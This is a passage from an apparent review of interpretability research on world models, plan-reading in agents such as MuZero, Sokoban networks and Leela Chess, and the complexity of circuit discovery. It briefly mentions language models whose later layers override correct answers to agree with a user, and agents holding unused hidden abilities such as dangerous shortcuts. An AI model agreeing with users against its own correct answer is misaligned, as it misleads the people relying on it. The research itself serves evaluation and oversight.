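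Similarly, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the same coherence tests, while the version trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. Random games include many positions that experts avoid. A robot trained only on expert repairs might likewise work well until someone left a valve in an unusual position.

### Kepler and Newton

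Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitational force that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that already worked with forces, masses and distances should learn this from few examples, but the transformer's predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predicted forces, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar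 systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

This method tests what information a network uses when it learns something new, whereas an ordinary probe tests what information is available. For Othello, Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled every possible board 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and checked how it labelled others. Two games that lead to the same board should get the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of one that started untrained. It was worse at giving different boards different labels, scoring 0.62 while the other scored 0.84.

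The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. When networks trained to output the full board got it wrong, the board they produced often still had exactly the right legal moves.

This is compatible with the earlier probe results, because a board can be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't rely on it in a new task. A transformer can also access all the previous moves at every step, so it doesn't have to carry a complete board forward and can compute only as much of it as the next move requires.

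Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

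They then varied how many past positions the network had access to and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts the quantity perfectly.

| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, which is all Newton's law needs. With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, so a developer who chose the best predictor would have ended up with Kepler's model.

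This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used a simpler task, with a fixed sun and the same strength of gravity in every system, and relied on probes, which show what information can be read from a network but not whether the network uses it. They also found that training on long records, as is usual for transformers, didn't lead to Newton's model. They suspect, but haven't shown, that only a model of the mechanism would work far from the training data.

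Someone evaluating a robot faces the same ambiguity. The robot might predict the pressure in a pipe by extending a familiar pressure curve or by tracking which valves are open. Both methods could work equally well on ordinary days, but only tracking the valves would help if someone closed a valve by hand.

### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested larger designs by training seven types of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It looked for ways to map one network's representations onto another's, and presents the results as more direct evidence that such networks learn the board. Agreement between different designs suggests that they learn something about the game itself, but they could still share mistakes. Letcher and colleagues' two MountainCar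 agents, for example, appeared to have nearly the same wrong model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites work outside games by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that linear probes could read the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical events, from the activations of Llama-2. The model learned these representations through ordinary training on text. But these places and dates are fixed, so reading them doesn't show that a model can follow a changing situation, as an agent must, or predict the effects of its own actions.

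Vafa and colleagues' 2024 tests included a very simple changing situation of this kind. They gave language models clues about which of three people sat in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models on this measure, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, did so 53% of the time. These models are several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. But the method is useful because it needs no access to activations and can reveal inconsistencies in a model that answers correctly.

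### Compared with recovery from choices

The bets described earlier recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone, so they work even when a company keeps its network private. Richens and colleagues add that their procedure is the same for every agent that meets their conditions, while observers may have to retrain a probe whenever the network or its environment changes.

An observer also needs a list of properties to probe for. Some methods search for recurring patterns in the activations without such a list, but someone still has to work out what each pattern means. Liu and colleagues could find the ellipses because they knew Kepler's laws, and an observer who looked only for forces would have missed the ellipses. Recovery from choices has a similar limit, because whoever writes the bets must be able to name the states.

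Probes usually read the state of the world, such as whether a bolt is seized, while bets reveal what an action will do to that state. A probe could in principle read a transition probability too, but it needs training examples in which that probability varies. A single bolt with a fixed 35% chance of coming free provides only one value, so the observer would need many bolts with different known probabilities, much as the Llama-2 probes needed many cities.

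A probe is also harder to evaluate when the robot is wrong about the bearing. An observer trains the probe to match the bearing's true condition, which may differ from what the robot represents. If the robot represents a worn bearing as good, a probe that reads this representation correctly will appear to be wrong.

The main advantage of probes is that they may find knowledge that bad planning hides, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the robot that follows a rule of thumb in long bets appears to assign the bolt a probability of 0.50, although it has the right probability, 0.35. A probe trained on enough other bolts might read 0.35 from the robot's activations.

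The observer could then check this reading with an intervention that raises the represented probability to 0.8. In long bets, the robot should still switch at the halfway point, because its rule of thumb ignores the probability. But in the short bet between one success and two failures in a row, it should change from betting on the failures to betting on the success.

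## Reading what an agent plans

A robot can represent the right probability for a bolt and still bet by a rule of thumb that ignores it, so an observer who has read the probability may not know what the robot will do. Even a robot that plans well may choose either the repair or the engineer given the same odds, depending on how much it values a working machine. To predict which plan the robot will follow, an observer has to know its goal and how it plans, or find the plan itself.

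*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition doesn't require a separate world model, so it also covers agents whose predictions are spread through a network.

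### Agents that search before they act

Dreamer and MuZero are families of agents that learn an explicit world model, but only MuZero searches through its model before each action. Dreamer's model learns by reconstructing the agent's observations, so a decoder can turn an imagined future into pictures that people can inspect. However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) notes that Dreamer uses imagined experience only to compute its policy. The pictures can expose mistakes in the model because they show what it predicts will happen if the agent keeps following its policy, but they don't show the agent comparing options before it acts.

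MuZero compresses the current state into a list of numbers and simulates many sequences of actions from there. For each simulated action, its model predicts the reward and the next list of numbers. At each point in a simulation, MuZero tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the current estimate of action a's value, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, out of N tries at that point. The constant c is about 1.25. The *policy prior* π(a) is the probability that a separate network, trained to imitate earlier searches, gives to a. When the search ends, MuZero favours the action it has tried most often.

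The most visited sequence of actions looks like a plan that an observer can read directly, but it reflects the agent's habits as well as the model's predictions. Suppose that after 100 tries the model rates two actions as equally valuable, and the policy prior gives one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.02. The second part of the formula is 0.125 for both when the search has tried the first action 59 times and the second once. An observer would see a strong preference for the first action, although the model predicts no difference in value.

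The simulated states are harder to read than the actions. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, values and search results. Its simulated states are lists of numbers, and nothing in its training requires them to describe what the agent would see. MuZero's simulated transitions can differ considerably from real ones, according to an earlier finding cited by He and colleagues.

In their own study, He and colleagues tested whether the model at least predicts rewards correctly. They trained 80 MuZero agents in three environments without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. For the agents' own behaviour, the predictions were highly accurate a step or two ahead but became less accurate further ahead. They then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the others. The model's error tended to be larger for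 sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

In a test of whether the models could support planning on their own, every action had the same prior, and random play inside the model replaced the value estimates. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. In the pole task it worked to some degree, but much worse than the same search with the true dynamics. The policy prior therefore seems to save time and also to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

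This makes rejected plans less informative than chosen ones. Suppose a robot of this kind never goes through the boiler room, and its model predicts a low reward for doing so. The prediction may explain the robot's choice, but it is poor evidence that the boiler room is a bad route, because the model is least reliable about routes the robot rarely takes.

### How often the plan comes true

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how well an agent's plan predicts its behaviour in Sokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

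The researchers trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, the network was correct 40% of the time when given only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when also given the most visited sequence from MuZero's search. If errors were independent, accuracy for each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Some errors are unavoidable because MuZero searches again after every step and may choose different actions.

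Chung and colleagues also tested two agents with no explicit model: IMPALA, an ordinary model-free agent, and DRC, whose network processes each board several times before it acts. Their activations improved the action predictions only moderately. In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of IMPALA and DRC did not improve these predictions. The colour had no effect on the reward, so the agents may not have represented it. An evaluator could have the same problem predicting whether a robot will cross a wet floor if the robot gets no reward for avoiding it, because its activations may not represent the water.

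Another way to predict what an agent will do is to run its policy in a simulator. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each IMPALA and DRC agent, let the policy act in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predicting network. These predictions were better than those from MuZero's plans, because the world model was close to perfect.

When the researchers deliberately made the world models worse, action predictions from simulation generally suffered more than predictions from plans. The worse models predicted faulty boards. In one, a smaller model let the agent push a box through a wall, and the blue square disappeared. In another, where a quarter of the agent's real actions failed at random, the agent gradually faded from view. A policy given such a board may act as it never would on a real one, whereas a planner can still follow a plan it formed from a poor model.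 For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more robust.

### Plans without a planner

DRC outperforms MuZero at Sokoban, and it solves more puzzles if it has to wait a few steps before its first move. Planning or complicated habits might explain this, so Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC network.

The researchers expected a plan to consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". They labeled the squares using what happened later in each game, then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 activations that each layer holds for a square. These probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than probes given the board itself, so their accuracy didn't come just from computing a sensible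 route from the board. The predicted directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes a step was missing.

The researchers could watch the plan form by reading it after each pass through the network. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles an obvious route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves kept improving, which would be expected if the agent was still planning.

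To test whether the plan affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 400 puzzles, each with a short and a long route. In 200, the agent could take either route to walk to the boxes, and in the other 200, it could push a box along either route. They changed the agent's activations to represent "never" on the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made random changes of similar size.

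| Layer | Agent's route: success | Random change | Box's route: success | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it. Their success also varied widely from one change to another. The plan's effect is therefore clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random changes almost never worked.

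In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that an observer can read another DRC network's plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the puzzle. In 59 of the grids, called path channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will later move from there in a given direction (some channels combine several directions). When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

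The weights between these channels show how the network builds a path. If "push right" is active on one square, the weights activate it on the next square to the right, because that is where the box will be after the push. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets. When a path hits a wall, the network produces negative numbers there. These spread back along the path and erase the steps that led to the wall, so that a different route can replace it. The weights therefore contain part of a transition model, even though nobody built one into the agent.

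Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to improve the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. When they multiplied the path-building weights by 1.4, the agent could hold longer paths in memory and solved a 40 × 40 puzzle.

This is about as close as anyone has come to reading both what an agent knows and what it plans, but Sokoban makes the job unusually easy. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for every square, so an observer knows where to look for each part of a plan. An observer wouldn't have such an obvious place to look for a maintenance robot's plan to find an engineer and report a fault. Even in Sokoban, the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

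### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela's developers trained the network to play well rather than for research. The network takes in a board and outputs a probability for each legal move. Leela normally combines it with a search, which the researchers removed.

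Researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning line and that the chess network Leela solved but a weaker network didn't. Before Leela made its first move, a probe predicted the move Leela would need to make after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

They also tested whether this information affected the first move. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into Leela's processing of the original. In the middle layers, the square where the later move would land mattered far more than most. Copying its activations at layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct first move by an average factor of about 6.6, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those of even the most influential of the 61 squares with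 no special role reduced the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

The 92% applies to positions the researchers chose as likely to require looking ahead, so it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as Leela's first move, often to capture a piece Leela has sacrificed. The evidence was weaker for the other puzzles.

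Jenner and colleagues followed only the winning line, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares plans. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, Leela often switched to the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Using a probe, he also found some information about moves as late as the seventh in a line, counting both players' moves. At that distance the probe was usually wrong, though still better than one on an untrained network. How far ahead Leela looked depended strongly on the type of position.

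### A plan the network doesn't follow

In all these puzzles, Leela went on to play the winning move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) looks at puzzles in which it didn't. To see what Leela would play if its later layers contributed nothing, the researchers passed the activations from each layer straight to the part of the network that outputs a move. Often a middle layer produced the correct move, but later layers replaced it with another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these cases, which they call *forgotten puzzles*.

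Leela's look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe predicted the next move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. Interventions on the square of that later move still changed the probability of the correct first move. But Leela played a different move, so an observer relying on the probe would have predicted a line that never took place.

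In the forgotten puzzles, Leela chose the wrong move even though it represented the winning line and its own evaluation usually favored the correct move. The network has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of these puzzles it gave Leela a better chance after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play overrides the plan in the last layers. Such a preference would usually be sensible in ordinary games.

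They tested this by changing the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%.

The explanation is plausible, but the 71.7% result is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Chess puzzles reward bold moves, so making Leela bolder should help even where it had no plan to restore. With the same change, Leela solved 34.4% of the puzzles for which no layer had found the solution. Across all the puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sandmann and colleagues also haven't worked out how the network implements the preference. Even if the explanation is wrong, the forgotten puzzles show that an observer who finds a plan still has to check whether it determines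 the final output.

A safety evaluator who finds a dangerous shortcut represented in a robot's activations can't conclude that the robot will ever take it. A robot that has always behaved cautiously may still have worked one out, and Sandmann and colleagues warn that such hidden abilities could affect behavior when conditions change.

### Plans in language models

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, so it isn't obvious that it plans. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhyme words in advance. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model's activations represented "rabbit" before it began the second line, and the finished line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word therefore shaped the words that led up to it, although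 one couplet can't show how often a plan read from a model's activations would be correct.

Jenner and colleagues cite research showing that an observer can, to some extent, read later words from a language model's earlier activations. That research didn't focus on whether this information affects the next word the model writes. Like Leela, language models can also override what they have computed. Sandmann and colleagues mention cases in which the middle layers contain a correct answer, but the later layers replace it after false examples in the prompt or because of a tendency to agree with the user.

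Developers often turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, in which it calls software tools, receives the results and decides what to do next. Such an agent may write down its plan, but how much an observer can read in advance depends on how the agent plans. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes some agents that write out a plan with several steps and others that decide only on the next step. An observer can compare a full written plan with what the agent later does. If the agent reasons one step at a time, the observer may be able to predict only the next tool call from its text.

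Many of these agents also keep written notes. A maintenance robot's notes might record that valve 12 sticks, that the pressure tool sometimes returns old readings, and that the owners want a report before any repair. Upreti and colleagues use "world model" to mean the information an agent maintains about its environment, its tools, its own limits and its task. A record belongs to this model if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise later actions.

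That condition matters because an agent can store a fact and fail to use it. The robot might record that valve 12 sticks, then waste an hour trying to turn it. Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail this way. Upreti and colleagues cite TRIP-Bench, a test in which an agent may need more than 150 tool calls on one task. The agents tested succeeded on at most half of the easier tasks and on fewer than 10% of the hardest. A success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because its notes were wrong, because it ignored them or because it planned badly.

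Upreti and colleagues propose testing agents by changing one thing at a time. An evaluator could insert a fact that contradicts something the agent learns later, or add steps between a fact and the moment when the agent needs it. The evaluator could also make a tool return different kinds of error and check whether the agent revises its plan or repeats the call. Upreti and colleagues expect agents with the same success rate to respond differently to these tests, and to fail in different ways once people start using them. They haven't run the experiments yet.

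The most direct test would resemble an intervention on activations. Suppose a robot has correctly noted that valve 12 is shut and is about to open it. An evaluator changes only the word "shut" to "open" in the notes. If the robot now skips the valve, the note affected its decision.

If the robot opens the valve anyway, the result is harder to interpret. The robot may never read its notes, or it may have noticed that the note conflicts with an earlier sensor reading and sensibly trusted the sensor. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator could repeat the test with the earlier reading deleted and the sensor switched off. If the robot then skips the valve, it does use its notes, at least when it has no better evidence.

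## The computational difficulty of finding the responsible mechanism

An evaluator who edits a robot's note and then sees it skip valve 12 knows that the note affected the decision, but not how. Similarly, an intervention using a probe may show that a robot fetches an engineer because it represents the bearing as worn, but not which parts of the network connect that representation to the action. To learn that, the evaluator has to find the *circuit*, a part of the network that suffices for the behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues could trace how a Sokoban network builds its plans because its activations correspond to known squares on the board. Most networks have no such known layout, so someone has to search for the circuit.

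A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Real networks are much larger. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 connections between the components of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The number of subsets of those connections has more than 23,000 digits.

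The time it takes to find an explanation is different from the explanation's size, which determines whether anyone can read it, and from the effort of checking that it is right. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit and takes no time to find or check, but it is too large to explain anything. A circuit of ten neurons might take years to find and a millisecond to check on one input, but checking it on every input the robot could receive might be impossible in practice.

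### What makes a search hard

A problem can have a huge number of possible answers and still be easy to solve. A computer can sort a shuffled deck of cards almost instantly, without trying every possible order. Computer scientists usually call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Trying every subset of components takes longer than polynomial time, because each extra component doubles the number of subsets.

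For many problems, a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a quick way to find one. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is in NP is *NP-complete*. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem in decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

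To prove that a new problem is hard, researchers use a *reduction*, which rewrites any case of a known hard problem as a case of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the known one too.

### Hiding a hard problem in a network

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, apply this approach to multilayer perceptrons, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a simple function. In their basic problem, an observer is given a network M, an input x and a limit u, and must find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) when all other neurons output zero. They prove that this problem is NP-complete.

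Adolfi and colleagues start from Clique, the problem of finding k people in a group who all know each other. A simplified construction shows how a question about people can become one about circuits. For k = 10, the network contains:

- a neuron for each person, which outputs 1 on the given input
- a neuron for each pair of people who know each other, which outputs 1 if the neurons for both people output 1, and 0 otherwise
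- an output neuron, which outputs 1 if at least 45 of the pair neurons output 1.

Ten people who all know each other form 45 pairs. The observer asks for a circuit of at most 55 neurons, not counting the input and output, that still outputs 1. It needs 45 pair neurons, which leaves room for ten person neurons, and ten people can form 45 pairs only if they all know each other. Anyone who could find the circuit quickly could therefore find the ten people quickly. (If the whole group has fewer than 45 pairs who know each other, the answer is obviously no.)

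This network has only two hidden layers, however large the group is, so keeping a network shallow doesn't make the search easy. Looking only for a small circuit doesn't make it easy either. Some NP-hard problems become manageable when one quantity is small, because the running time grows explosively only with that quantity. Researchers widely believe that Clique doesn't become manageable in this way when k is small. Adolfi and colleagues show that their problem has the same kind of hardness, called W[1]-hardness, when the observer limits the network's depth, the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit.

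### Settling for less

Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Fast methods also can't guarantee a circuit as close to the smallest, in percentage terms, as the observer likes. The percentage result alone doesn't rule out a fast method that always returns a circuit at most twice the smallest size, for example. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several methods that give the right answer only with high probability, or only in nearly all cases.

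They examine other things an observer might ask for. In this table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists:

| What the observer wants | For one known input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | harder still |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
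| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | fast | unknown |

The circuit in the last row is called *quasi-minimal*. To find one in a network of 100 neurons, the observer puts them in some order and removes the first 50. If the behaviour survives, the observer removes 25 more; if not, the observer puts 25 back. After at most seven tests of this kind, the observer might find that the network still works without the first 37 neurons but fails when the 38th is also removed. That leaves a circuit of 63 neurons, one of which is known to be essential to it. The search is fast, but it doesn't show whether the other 62 are needed, so the explanation may be far too large.

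Looking for single neurons that respond to a concept is also fast. An observer can check each neuron in turn to see whether it is always active when the bearing is worn and never when it is good. But such a neuron may not exist, and finding one doesn't explain what the network does with it.

### Checking every input

To predict what a robot will do in new situations, an evaluator needs a circuit that matches the robot's network on every input, which makes checking the circuit hard too. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) show in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a network can compute any logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a neuron that outputs 1 − x computes "not", and a neuron that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative, computes "and". Any other logical formula can be built from these two operations.

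Suppose a robot calls an engineer if an alarm sounds, or if some complicated formula about valve positions is true. An evaluator proposes a circuit that contains only the path from the alarm to the call. This circuit gives the right output for every input exactly when no combination of valve positions makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula can ever be true is an NP-complete problem, so a fast way to check circuits would also be a fast way to solve this problem. A computer could try all of the roughly one billion combinations for 30 valves, but it couldn't try them all for 100.

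One input combination on which the circuit fails is enough to show that it is wrong, but showing that it is right requires ruling out failure on every combination. Problems in which a "no" answer can be confirmed quickly form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are *coNP-complete*. Finding a small circuit that is right about every input combination combines the difficulty of searching for candidates with the difficulty of checking each one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this combined problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe contains problems harder than any in NP. They think this partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data often fail on other data.

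The same imbalance appears when someone wants to remove a sensor. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when a system can lose an input without changing any of its decisions. An evaluator can prove that a robot needs its humidity sensor by finding two situations that differ only in humidity and require different actions, but proving that the robot doesn't need it requires showing that no such pair exists. Simas proves that checking that no such pair exists is coNP-complete when a compact program computes each action's score, even with only two actions.

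If every combination of readings can occur, the smallest set of inputs that preserves all the decisions is unique and consists of the inputs that are individually necessary. This can fail when some combinations never occur. For example, if two gauges always agree, the robot can do without either one but perhaps not both. The evaluator then has to choose which inputs to keep and check that they preserve the decisions. Simas proves that deciding whether any set within a given size limit does so is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

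Simas tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose input consisted of 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the classifier's answers on 510 test inputs, but preserving them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs took 15. Because the classifier was a decision tree, Simas could compare its branches instead of trying every input. The result concerns inputs, not internal circuits, but it shows how an explanation that passes every test can still leave out something the system uses.

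### Models that are easier to question

Barceló and colleagues compare how hard it is to explain single decisions made by decision diagrams (which include ordinary decision trees), single weighted sums with a threshold, and multilayer networks. Each model takes a list of yes-or-no inputs and answers yes or no.

| Question | Decision diagram | Weighted sum | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
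| Do these inputs guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs give a yes? | fast | hard | hard |

Suppose a robot adds 4 points for a whine, 2 for heat and 1 for a burning smell, and calls an engineer at 4 points or more. If it observes all three, an evaluator can find the shortest sufficient reason for the call by taking the inputs from heaviest to lightest until they total at least 4 points. Here, the whine alone is enough. In a multilayer network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so ranking them doesn't work.

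Neither of the simpler models is better on every question. The shortest reason for a decision tree's output can be hard to find, even though people can read the tree from top to bottom. A computer could easily answer questions about a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, but the sum would be too long for a person to understand by reading it. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only part of what people mean by interpretability.

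They also find that, under a further assumption from complexity theory, the smallest change is harder to find for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with six. This is compatible with the result of Adolfi and colleagues, because a problem can be intractable in a shallow network and even harder in a deep one.

### What the proofs leave open

These worst-case results imply that no fast method works for every network, unless the usual assumptions are wrong. But the network with a neuron for each person was built to contain a hard problem, and training may rarely produce anything like it. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have helpful structure, such as many redundant circuits that a simple search would easily find. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often give conflicting results or return circuits that don't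 reproduce the behaviour. That evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

Because the search for a circuit on a single input is NP-complete, an observer can efficiently translate it into a logical formula and give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that often handles large formulas well despite the difficulty of the worst case. No similarly efficient translation is known for the version that covers all inputs.

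The proofs also address a stricter problem than an evaluator may need to solve. A circuit of 40 neurons could be useful even if one of 35 exists. Adolfi and colleagues leave for future work how much easier the search becomes if the circuit only has to approximate the network's output.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, relax the problem by looking for circuits whose output provably stays within a set tolerance of the network's output for every input in a small region around a few chosen examples. Testing samples can't establish this, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. They join the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and give it to a *verifier*, a program that calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ. They search by removing one component at a time,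 and keep each removal if the verifier shows that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

They compared this with an ordinary search that tests each removal only on the examples themselves. The components were single neurons in the digit network, and in the other networks they were filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

| Task | Components in the network | Time per provable circuit | Average provable circuit | Ordinary circuits that held across the region |
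|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 3 minutes | 6.8 | 9.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 10 minutes | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 17 minutes | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Small photographs | 72 | 50 minutes | 19.2 | 46.5% |

The ordinary search took less than a third of a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the region. The slower search found circuits that provably held throughout the region and were only slightly larger.

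The guarantee covers only small changes to the examples. For the digits, each input number could change by at most 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed changes of 0.05, the average circuit grew to almost 29 of the 31 neurons, too many to explain much.

These circuits also depend on setting the removed components to zero, though they might never all be zero at once in normal use. A second guarantee covers any values the removed components could take for inputs in the region. Circuits with this guarantee took 3 to 90 minutes to find. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits from ordinary searches that set removed components to zero or to their average met the same standard.

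The networks are tiny by current standards. Checking the photograph network took about 41 seconds for each of its 72 components. At that rate, checking each of the 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B once would take about 38 days, and each check would be far slower in a larger network, if the verifier could complete it at all. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models, though it is improving quickly.

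### Several smallest circuits

A guarantee that a circuit works doesn't show that it is the only one that does. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two on-off inputs, x and y, and six components. Component A copies y, B and C both copy x, D and E each output 1 if x and y differ, and F always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its components output 1. B and C cancel out, as do D and E, so the network's output always equals y.

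"Minimal" could mean at least four things here. The last column shows how many checks a search needs in a network of 72 components:

| What the search guarantees | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | all six (A is essential) | 7 |
| Removing any one component breaks it | A, B and C | up to 2,628 |
| Removing any combination breaks it | B and D | 72, under a condition |
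| No working circuit is smaller | A | no practical limit known |

A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at A, B and C, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though A works alone. The condition in the third row is that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The toy network violates this condition, since A works but A and B together don't. Hadad and colleagues prove that their two guarantees together can ensure the condition, provided that the second covers at least the same region as the first and a technical requirement holds.

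The circuit formed by B and D shares no components with A, yet each circuit is enough to produce the output, and neither contains anything unnecessary. An observer who found A would report that the network copies y, while one who found B and D would report that it combines x with a comparison of x and y. Both would have found a correct circuit, and A's smaller size wouldn't show that the network relies on A alone.

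### Circuits that change with the method

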